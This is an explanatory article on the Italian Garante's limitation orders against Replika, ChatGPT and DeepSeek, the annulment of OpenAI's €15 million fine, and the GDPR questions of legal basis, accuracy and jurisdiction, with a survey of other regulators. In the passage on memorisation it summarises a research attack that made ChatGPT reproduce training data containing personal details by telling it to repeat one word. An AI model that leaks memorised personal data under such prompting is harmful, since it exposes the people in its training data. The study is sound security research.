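# Should privacy regulators block chatbots? Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and what other regulators did

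## What did Italy's regulator order, and how did the companies respond?

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is the independent public authority that enforces data protection law in Italy. Since 2023 it has ordered the operators of three chatbots, Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

Chatbots process personal data in several ways. Developers train the language models on huge amounts of text, most of it from the web, which includes many facts about people who may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, told the Italian authority, the Garante, that it could not exclude this information in advance because its models need it to learn how language works, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024; a *provvedimento* is an order or decision). Users also share details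 of their own lives in conversation, and the chatbot makes statements, some of which are false, about real people.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, has been in force since 2018 and also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Any processing must rest on at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, which include consent, the performance of a contract and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the company's interest. Companies must also tell people what they do with their data, keep it accurate and build safeguards into their services. Under Article 58(2)(f), an authority can issue a limitation order, which stops or restricts processing temporarily or permanently; "block" is the everyday word for its effect on users.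 Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company with an EU establishment answers for cross-border processing mainly to the authority in the country of its main establishment. The Garante held that none of the operators had such an establishment when it stepped in, so it dealt with them itself.

### Replika

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, is a "virtual companion" that the user can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante's first limitation order against a chatbot of this kind, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), opens with press reports of tests people had run on the app. The Garante's president issued the order as an urgent measure.

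Children were the main concern. As the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) later set out, Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not stop the conversation when users made clear that they were under age, and children risked receiving sexually explicit replies. The president also rejected a contract as the legal basis for processing children's data.

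Luka blocked access from Italy in its app and on its website, then asked the Garante in March and again in April to lift the order. In June it promised to offer Italian users a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content, using the payment card as an age check. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions. Luka had to show an updated privacy policy before sign-up, put an age gate (a request for a date of birth) on every registration page, and impose a waiting period on anyone who failed it, so that a child could not just enter a different year. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, and to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Three weeks later Luka reported that it had met all six conditions and would apply the measures in Italy when the service reopened.

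The investigation lasted until April 2025. In 2023, Luka had claimed that its mobile app had an age gate before the order, and that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge of the case. It supplied no company name or document for the Dutch establishment, and it filed no defence when the Garante brought formal charges in 2024. The Garante found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no age check, no properly identified legal basis and an inadequate privacy policy. It dropped the charges about children's consent because it reasoned that Luka did not offer the service to children. The Garante fined Luka €5 million and opened a new investigation into how Luka trains its model, according to its press release *AI* (2025). Luka appealed.

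According to the 2025 decision, the Garante's technicians tested the age checks that Luka had built in response to the order and got round them without much trouble. A user who had lied about their age at sign-up could later enter their true date of birth in the profile and keep using the chatbot. Users could avoid the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browser window and registering with a new email address, even one that did not exist. The software meant to detect children from their language reacted only to special cases, such as a user saying outright that they were under 18. The order worked better on the legal basis for using data. Luka rewrote its policy to set out a ground for each use, and the Garante asked for nothing more on that point.

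### ChatGPT: the order of 30 March 2023

Eight weeks after the Replika order, the Garante used the same emergency procedure against ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) noted that this made Italy the first Western country to block the chatbot. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, acted alone, which the authority's internal rules allow when there is no time to convene the board. Such a measure lapses unless the board ratifies it within thirty days, and the board did so on 8 April.

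The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) is a short document that gives each of its four findings about a sentence:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its models.
- What ChatGPT produced about people did not always match the facts, so the processing was inaccurate.
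- OpenAI did not verify users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people of 13 and over, and younger children could therefore receive answers unsuited to their development.

The president cited five articles of the GDPR together. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarizes them as the general principles of processing (Article 5), lawfulness (6), children's consent (8), the duty to inform (13) and data protection by design (25).

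Two of the Garante's findings, "no information" and "no legal basis", became narrower after it investigated. OpenAI did have a privacy policy on 30 March 2023, in a version dated 14 March. In January 2024 the Garante charged that the policy was available only in English, was hard to find before signing up, did not make clear to users that their conversations were used for training, and left out non-users. On the legal basis, its charge by then was that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen one before launching ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch, and that by 24 February 2023 it had a draft assessment relying on legitimate interest. The narrower charges are still serious, and the omission of non-users is hard to explain away.

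The order also does not mention the data breach that had put ChatGPT in the news. On 20 March a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. Names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers may also have been visible to strangers. OpenAI notified 440 people in Italy and said that it had fixed the bug on the day it found it. The Garante stressed the breach in the press release announcing the order, and wrote in 2024 that news of it had prompted the whole investigation, but the order itself refers only to "numerous media reports" on how the service worked. The legal case for the block therefore rested on ongoing features of ChatGPT, which had been open to the public for four months.

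The order restricted the processing of the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. It did not require anyone to make a website unreachable. OpenAI chose to comply by cutting off Italian users, as Liguori and Foco reported. That was the practical way to stop collecting new conversations, but it could do nothing about Italians whose data was already in the training text, whom the order also appeared to cover.

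### The nine conditions

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the authority's board by video on 5 April. In letters over the next two days, the company promised to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the restriction. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions and stated that the restriction would be suspended as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven. OpenAI reported on those seven on 28 April. The table lists the conditions alongside OpenAI's own account of what it did.

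| Condition | Deadline (2023) | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining the use of personal data in training, for users and non-users alike | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
| 2. Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Set up a form for objections and erasure requests, for users across Europe |
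| 3. Give them a tool to have false data about them corrected or, where that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or form; said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register, and existing users at their next login | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5. Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
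| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that shuts out minors on the basis of the age they declare | 30 April | Refused anyone declaring an age under 13; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Sent a list of options in May; chose an outside firm in September |
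| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks, although OpenAI had not fully met every condition. The clearest gap was the correction of false data. A language model has no entry for a person that an engineer can look up and amend, and in April OpenAI could say only that its research continued. By November 2023 it had a fuller answer, which the Garante recorded. OpenAI corrected errors where it could, for instance by further training, and where that failed it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Someone about whom ChatGPT spread a falsehood could therefore hope that it would stop repeating the falsehood, but had no assurance that it would give a true answer. The third condition allowed erasure as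 a fallback, but keeping information out of the answers does not erase it from the model.

OpenAI's age gate was also looser than the Garante's wording. The regulator's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) said that new users would have to declare that they were adults, but OpenAI also let in teenagers who declared that a parent had agreed. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because the gate relied on whatever the user typed.

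OpenAI and the Garante quarrelled openly over the information campaign. On 15 May OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the ninth condition with an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, notices in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and a page on its own website. It also proposed making an educational video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, and demanded a new plan by the next day. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and would hardly reach the intended audience, which was everyone in Italy whose data had probably been used in training. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

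Age verification went more smoothly. In May, OpenAI sent the authority five options, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and the authority told the company to choose for itself. In September, OpenAI chose Yoti, a specialist firm that could estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. After a short trial, Italian users could choose between the selfie, a scan of an identity document and a small temporary card charge. Yoti gave OpenAI only the result and a session number.

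The conditions did not specify what legal basis OpenAI needed for the data it had collected from the web about people who were not users. The order of 30 March had objected to the legal basis for collection and training in general, but the fifth condition dealt only with training on users' data. Even for users, the Garante kept the right to examine OpenAI's choice of legal basis later. Its investigation continued after the service returned and ended in a €15 million fine in December 2024, which the Court of Rome annulled in March 2026.

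### DeepSeek

Luka and OpenAI had both complied before negotiating, but the third case, involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek, went differently from the start. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot had become a worldwide success, the authority sent questions to the two companies that run it, based in Hangzhou and Beijing. According to the Garante's press release *IA* (2025), the authority asked which personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, what they used for training, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. The companies had 20 days to answer.

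Reuters reported in *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection* that the DeepSeek app had disappeared from the Italian app stores by the following day. The companies wrote that they had removed the app themselves, that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply entirely unsatisfactory in its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and its full board issued a limitation order on 30 January.

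The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) deals first with the claim about the Italian market. Officials had checked that day and found the app gone but the website still working in Italy. New registrations were restricted, and the reason given on the site was "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in as usual. The board therefore concluded that the companies did offer the service to people in Italy, which is the test in Article 3(2)(a) for applying the GDPR to a business outside the EU.

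It then listed the violations. The companies had failed to cooperate with the authority because they left the main questions unanswered (Article 31). Their privacy policy was incomplete and existed only in English (Articles 12 to 14), and it did not specify a legal basis for each use of data (Article 6). The lack of information made it harder for people to exercise their rights of access, correction and erasure (Chapter III). The companies had not appointed a representative in the EU (Article 27). Lastly, they stored the data in China, which the board treated as a breach of the rules on security (Article 32). Most of this was evident from the privacy policy and the one-day reply, and the missing representative and the English-only policy are simple matters of fact. The finding about China needed an argument, but the board did not explain in the order what was insecure about storing the data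 there.

The form of the DeepSeek order is also odd. The restrictions on Replika and ChatGPT were provisional, and the authority later attached conditions for lifting them. The DeepSeek order is "definitive" and declares the processing unlawful. Yet the board imposed it urgently, to apply until it completed an investigation it was only then opening, and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end. Article 58(2)(f) permits definitive limitations, but it is unusual to impose one two days after the first letter, before the inquiry that would ordinarily justify it. The companies' position partly explains this, since there was little to negotiate with a business that denied being in Italy. As a result, DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, never received a list of things to put right.

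The order only partly worked. The journalist Alessandro Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it and that the website was still available. The authority had written to an association of smaller internet providers to point out the offence, but Italian law does not let it order them to block sites in privacy cases. Providers must, however, block illegal betting and pirated football. The association replied that it was open to talks but would not block anything unless required to. The authority was considering seeking help from Agcom, the communications regulator, or asking Parliament for a new law. It is uncertain whether DeepSeek is still reachable from Italy in late 2026 and where the investigation stands.

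### Character.AI

The most recent case, which resembles Replika's, concerns Character.AI, an American service that lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante opened an investigation in November 2024 and decided it on 3 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation. The authority fined the operator, Character Technologies, €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's fine, and ordered corrective measures. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* summarises the grounds as gaps in the privacy notice, a late risk assessment, the late appointment of an EU representative, and weaknesses in the protection of minors and in age checks. Neither account mentions a block at any point in the twenty months, whereas the authority restricted Replika first and investigated afterwards.

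## Does data protection law support a block, and who may order one?

A limitation order can fail in court either because the GDPR doesn't forbid what the chatbot's operator does, or because the GDPR forbids it but leaves enforcement to another country's authority. Scholars have mainly debated how far the GDPR applies to language models. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance that annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine, considered only which authority was responsible for enforcement.

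### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR protects any information about a person who could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Lawyers disagree on whether a language model holds such information, because a model consists of billions of numerical weights rather than an archive of the text it learned from. Software first cuts that text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training then adjusts the weights until the model predicts well which token comes next. After training, the developer can discard the text.

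In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that the weights capture statistical relations between fragments of language, and that no fragment carries information about an individual. Attackers can sometimes recover training text, but the authority thought this could take too much effort to count as reasonably likely. On this view, keeping a model on a server does not count as processing personal data, nobody can demand the correction of the model itself, and a company may lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The authority said the GDPR still covers training, users' prompts and the chatbot's answers.

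The main reply comes from research on memorisation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and reproduced passages of its training data, some containing real people's contact details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word. A filter against that prompt would stop the attack but leave the passages in the model's weights. Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had argued in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) that the law might have to treat models vulnerable to such attacks as personal data. The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal takes a middle position, arguing that the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another, depending on whether the user is reasonably likely to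 write a prompt that extracts it.

In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, said that whether an AI model is anonymous must be decided case by case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked for the opinion after long talks with Meta about training on Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting that data from it and of obtaining the data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The developer has to document this. The test is closer to the position of Hamburg's critics than to Hamburg's own. The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues attacked would probably have failed it.

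This dispute matters less for a block than its prominence suggests. A chatbot that takes in prompts and makes statements about people processes personal data even on Hamburg's view, and an authority can restrict that processing. Whether the model itself contains personal data matters more for harsher remedies. In the same opinion, the EDPB said that authorities could respond to unlawful training with a fine or a temporary limitation on processing, and could order the developer to erase the model if milder measures were not enough and erasure was proportionate.

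### Can scraped text have a legal basis?

A company that relies on legitimate interest must first show that the interest is lawful and real and that it needs the data to pursue it. Only then is the interest weighed against people's rights. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that building a chatbot can be such an interest. The rest of the test depends on the facts, including whether people could expect this use of their data and whether the company let them object.

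Developers won a significant ruling in May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. The court held, in summary proceedings, that legitimate interest could be a sufficient legal basis. But Meta could notify its users in advance and give them a form for objections. A company that scrapes the open web has no such contact with the people whose data it collects, and many of them will never learn that it did so. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that large-scale scraping conflicts with nearly all the basic principles of privacy law. Scraped text also includes facts about people's health, religion and sex lives. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of such data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. This is the most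 serious difficulty for developers, because they cannot overcome it by showing that their interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has firmly opposed training on private messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), it announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages reached through AI agents, and that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". It has been more guarded about training on public posts. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *DPC Annual Report 2025* that the DPC had required changes from Meta and LinkedIn but had not found either company's training compliant.

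### Can a model correct or forget?

People can have false data about them corrected and, in many situations, have their data erased. OpenAI responded to the Garante in 2023 by suppressing information in ChatGPT's replies when it could not correct it. If the Hamburg regulator is right that the model holds no personal data, the law can require nothing more. Otherwise, the filter hides the data without erasing it.

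Retraining a model without a person's data would remove it properly, but no developer could afford to do that for every request, so researchers have looked for cheaper "unlearning" methods that alter an existing model. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues warned in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that removing data from a model does not guarantee that the same information will stay out of its answers, because the model may reconstruct it from what remains. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to keep data accurate, not perfection, which leaves developers some room, but the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT rejected technical impossibility as an excuse. A regulator could reasonably demand a working complaints procedure and good filters, but would find it much harder to justify keeping a chatbot offline until its developer can edit facts about individuals inside the model. The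 Garante did not insist on that in 2023.

The European Commission wants to ease several of these rules. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which has one part on data, privacy and AI and another that amends the AI Act (Technology's Legal Edge, *Digital autofocus*, 2025). Its GDPR changes would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and would allow sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it. They would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that it depends on whether the company holding the information could identify anyone. In February 2026 the EDPB urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. In June, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) still treated the outcome as open. It is unclear how far the European Parliament and the member states have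 got since. Until they adopt a change, authorities have to apply the present text.

### Objections to the 2023 order

The order of 30 March 2023 has weaknesses unrelated to how language models work. The Garante's president did not explain why the matter could not wait for the board, which met nine days later. The order also does not mention the data breach, which would have been the best evidence of urgency.

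The reasoning was also thin. Under Recital 129 of the GDPR, an authority's measures should be necessary and proportionate, and it should give written reasons and hear anyone a measure would harm before taking it. The president's brief order did not discuss a milder step, such as a deadline. The Garante sent OpenAI its first list of questions on 4 April, five days after restricting the service.

A third worry is fragmentation, since every EU authority had the same power over OpenAI at the time and could have set its own conditions. ADVANT Nctm's lawyers describe parallel and fragmented proceedings as a real risk for any AI company without an EU establishment. The legal scholar Cappai (2025) uses the OpenAI case to show how many different approaches the existing rules allow. In 2023 the risk stayed mostly theoretical, because other authorities opened investigations but issued no blocks.

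The Garante defends the order as a precaution. In April 2023 it also assured OpenAI that it did not intend to slow the development of AI. Its decision of November 2024 called the restriction a *provvedimento cautelare*, an interim protective measure handled alongside the investigation, and said that ChatGPT's processing "could" have breached the law in the four respects listed. Calling the order a precaution is a fair answer to the complaint about brevity, since an interim measure needs only a well-founded suspicion and the proof can follow, but it does not explain why the Garante acted so quickly. No court examined that question, because OpenAI negotiated instead of fighting the order.

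### Decision no. 755: the €15 million fine

The Garante's board adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify the Garante of the breach of 20 March 2023 (Article 33);
- failed to prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began to process personal data (Articles 5(2) and 6);
- published an inadequate privacy policy (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13);
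- launched without a system to check users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1));
- not carried out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 (Article 83(5)(e)).

This list does not include false statements about people, which were one of the four grounds for the 2023 block. It also omits Article 8, on children's consent, which the Garante had included in its January 2024 charges. The legal-basis violation concerns only when OpenAI chose its legal basis, so whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped text remains open.

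Besides the fine, OpenAI had to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It had 60 days to submit a plan and 45 days to start once the Garante approved it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante had never used its power under Italian law to impose a campaign as a penalty before.

OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy in the period concerned. That comparison has limited legal weight, because the GDPR caps fines for these violations at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator made a more useful comparison, with the €20 million fine given to Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs scraped off the web. OpenAI's €15 million fine seemed high next to that, although the commentator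 thought the violations themselves "difficult to contest on the merits".

### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI sued on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. A single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the entire decision on 18 March 2026.

The dispute depended on timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. The Garante brought its charges on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which made the commission the lead authority under the one-stop-shop. The Garante issued its fine in November 2024.

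The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that ended before 15 February 2024. It had sent Ireland the material on violations it considered ongoing, and kept the rest. In its view, who may punish a violation depends on the rules in force when the violation occurred, and OpenAI had no lead authority in 2022 and 2023.

The GDPR does not state what happens when a company acquires an establishment during a case, so the judge turned to the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which is not binding but which she treated as authoritative. Under the opinion, a company that creates its main establishment in the EU while a case is pending benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority. The original authority keeps its competence only if it has already made a final decision, which the Garante had not done by February 2024.

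Both sides relied on paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations. The Garante took this as a limit on the rule, but the judge read it as a remark about frequency, because a company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one. She also made a stronger, practical argument that if competence depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the facts of each violation before it knew whether the authority could act, and two authorities could end up sharing one case, as had happened here. She noted that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

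She rejected the Garante's argument about the rules in force at the time, because only OpenAI's circumstances had changed, not the law. She also found that none of the exceptions to the one-stop-shop applied. These exceptions let a national authority handle purely local cases, take urgent measures, and handle cases that the lead authority declines. She did not decide the other nine grounds, which ranged from the breach to the size of the fine, and each side bore its own costs because the questions were new.

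One supporting argument in the judgment is weak. The judge cited two rulings of Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, for the rule that the Garante can penalise a business only if it has a company or stable organisation in Italy. Applied generally, that rule would prevent penalties against any business based wholly outside the EU. Yet the judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, when OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU.

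In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga dispute the central reasoning. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. In that case nobody could punish OpenAI for the launch. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. Opinion 8/2019 counts against their argument to some extent, because the EDPB plainly expected the new lead authority to carry on with a transferred case. But the EDPB's ChatGPT task force mentioned transfers only for continuing violations, the distinction the Garante had drawn.

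### What happened to the file

The Garante can appeal only to the Court of Cassation, and only on points of law. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, on 19 March 2026, before it had the full reasons, the Garante could not yet decide whether to appeal. No report of an appeal has appeared since, and the press summary of its 2 July annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2026), does not mention one.

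ADVANT Nctm's lawyers expected Ireland to take over the alleged violations, but Ireland does not appear to have announced a formal inquiry into the launch of ChatGPT. Its Data Protection Commission closed a complaint that the Dutch authority had forwarded in April 2024, through what appears to be an amicable settlement (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It also reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment before the company launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU, as McCann FitzGerald reports. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. It may improve new products, but it does not determine whether OpenAI broke the law in 2022 and 2023.

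### Who can block a chatbot now?

The ruling did not affect the 2023 block, which the Garante imposed before the one-stop-shop covered OpenAI. OpenAI had registered its Irish subsidiary six days before the order, but the judge applied the one-stop-shop only from the date the Irish authority recognized the company, almost eleven months later.

Every national authority keeps its full powers over a company with no EU establishment. The Garante continued to use these powers in 2025, when it provisionally restricted DeepSeek and a British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that produces fake nude images of real people. Appointing an EU representative, as Character.AI's operator belatedly did, does not bring a company under the one-stop-shop.

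Christakis and Monga warn that DeepSeek could exploit the ruling. About a dozen authorities are investigating the company in parallel, and if it obtained a recognised establishment shortly before one of them issued a fine, all the pending cases would lapse. A letterbox company should not be enough, because the EDPB's Opinion 4/2024 of February 2024 states that a company's head office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it takes the decisions about data processing and can have them carried out. It is uncertain whether the Italian block would survive such a move. The Garante called its DeepSeek order "definitive" but issued it at the start of an investigation, so a court would have to decide whether it was the kind of final decision that settles which authority is competent.

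The Garante would need to use Article 66 to block ChatGPT today. This article lets any authority concerned take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months in exceptional circumstances, provided that it informs the other authorities, the EDPB and the Commission and gives its reasons. The authority can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision on lasting measures. The Garante used the article against TikTok in January 2021, after the death of a ten-year-old girl in Palermo. Hamburg used it that year against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, but the EDPB declined to order lasting measures. In 2023 Norway used it to temporarily ban Meta's behavioural advertising, and the EDPB turned this into a ban across the European Economic Area.

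The four-week restriction of ChatGPT would have fitted within Article 66's three-month limit. The reasoning in the 2023 order would have been harder to defend, because Article 66 makes urgency a legal condition and the order did not explain why the case was urgent.

National authorities can also act outside the GDPR, under the ePrivacy rules. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta €805 million under these rules, even though Meta's EU headquarters is in Ireland. *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, by the lawyer Rocco Panetta, describes the rules as enforceable in their own right. The one-stop-shop does not apply to them. However, they mainly concern electronic communications and access to people's devices, so they are of little use against a model trained on scraped text.

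## What did regulators elsewhere do instead?

When the Garante restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, every other EU authority could have issued the same order, but none did. They wrote to OpenAI, opened files and shared information with each other, and the German authorities eventually passed their files to Ireland's regulator without reaching a decision. Regulators outside Europe mostly left chatbots running too. The toughest order outside Europe came from Brazil and concerned the training of AI models.

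### Europe's split over ChatGPT

Germany seemed the most likely to follow Italy. Three days after ChatGPT went offline in Italy, VOA reported that Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, had told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that a block was possible in Germany "in principle". But he outlined no plans, and the decision was not his, because the German states supervise private companies.

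Germany's state authorities chose to question OpenAI. Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023), a law firm's survey of the reactions, reports that on 13 April 2023 the commissioner for Hesse said he shared the Garante's concerns but warned against "hasty assessments". He sent OpenAI a long questionnaire that month and another in October. The subjects included the legal basis for processing, the protection of children, data security and transfers outside the EU, according to a document of the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament. In March 2025 the state authorities with formal proceedings against OpenAI agreed to close them and send the material to Ireland, according to *Grundrechte wahren* (2025), a press release by the Datenschutzkonferenz, Germany's joint conference of data protection authorities. After two years of work they had issued no ruling,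 and their findings described ChatGPT as it had been in 2023.

Helen Dixon, who led Ireland's Data Protection Commission, opposed bans. At a Bloomberg conference in April 2023, she said her office was still trying to understand large language models and where their training data came from. Computing's *Ireland's DPC against banning chatbots* quotes her as wanting to discuss these questions before "rushing into prohibitions that really aren't going to stand up". Nobody ever tested her prediction that a ban would fail in court. Her caution makes sense for the legal basis of training and the accuracy of answers, where a regulator does need to know how a model works. It is less persuasive for the Garante's complaints about age checks and the privacy policy, which anyone could have verified quickly.

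France's data protection authority, the CNIL, did not copy the Italian order, but the order still created work for it. On 13 April, the CNIL announced that it was examining five complaints about ChatGPT, including one from the member of parliament Eric Bothorel. The complaints had arrived since the Italian order, according to a presentation that June by the CNIL's Félicien Vallet, which also lists meetings with French AI companies and a new action plan on AI (Vallet, 2023). *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, said France should regulate innovation instead of blocking the chatbot.

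Spain's authority, the AEPD, opened a preliminary investigation on its own initiative on the same day as the French announcement. At the start of April, it had asked the EDPB to make ChatGPT a priority for joint action, according to *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023).

People in these countries did gain something from the Italian order, because they too could use OpenAI's new form for objections and erasure requests.

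### The EDPB task force

The EDPB took up the Spanish request at an online meeting on 13 April 2023. The Garante briefed the other members on the ChatGPT case, and the members decided to set up a task force to exchange information and cooperate on possible enforcement. The minutes, *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), give consistency as the main reason. Joining was optional. The task force had no power to give OpenAI orders, and each authority could still act alone.

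The board did not specify the task force's mandate until January 2024. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the members were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinate what they told the public, and quickly identify issues that needed a common approach. They published their preliminary views on 23 May 2024, more than a year after the task force began and three months after Ireland became OpenAI's lead authority.

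The task force treated collecting training data, preparing it, training the model, and using people's prompts as separate steps that each need a legal basis. It did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for OpenAI, but it described safeguards that could tip the balance in the company's favour. A developer could define precisely what it collects, exclude some kinds of data and sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before and after training. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by an Irish law firm, notes that the task force accepted that nobody can examine such large collections item by item, but OpenAI would still have to prove that its safeguards worked.

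The task force was firmer on accuracy. It thought that warning users about unreliable answers helped them avoid misreading ChatGPT's output, but was "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). The task force did not set out what would be sufficient, but its view supported the Garante on one of the four grounds for the 2023 block.

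The task force also said that fairness barred OpenAI from using its terms of service to make users responsible for the lawfulness of what they typed in. To respect people's rights, OpenAI had to improve how it handled requests, because it tended to steer people towards erasure when they asked for a correction. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* points out that the task force's refusal to accept technical impossibility as an excuse could have far-reaching effects.

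This helped the authorities coordinate by giving them a common questionnaire and vocabulary. But it set no deadline for OpenAI, and the national investigations that were supposed to apply it mostly ended in transfers to Ireland.

### Canada's three-year investigation

Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 4 April 2023, days after the Italian order. It followed a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT*, 2023). The commissioners of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the investigation. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, and the four offices published their findings on 6 May 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*,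 2026).

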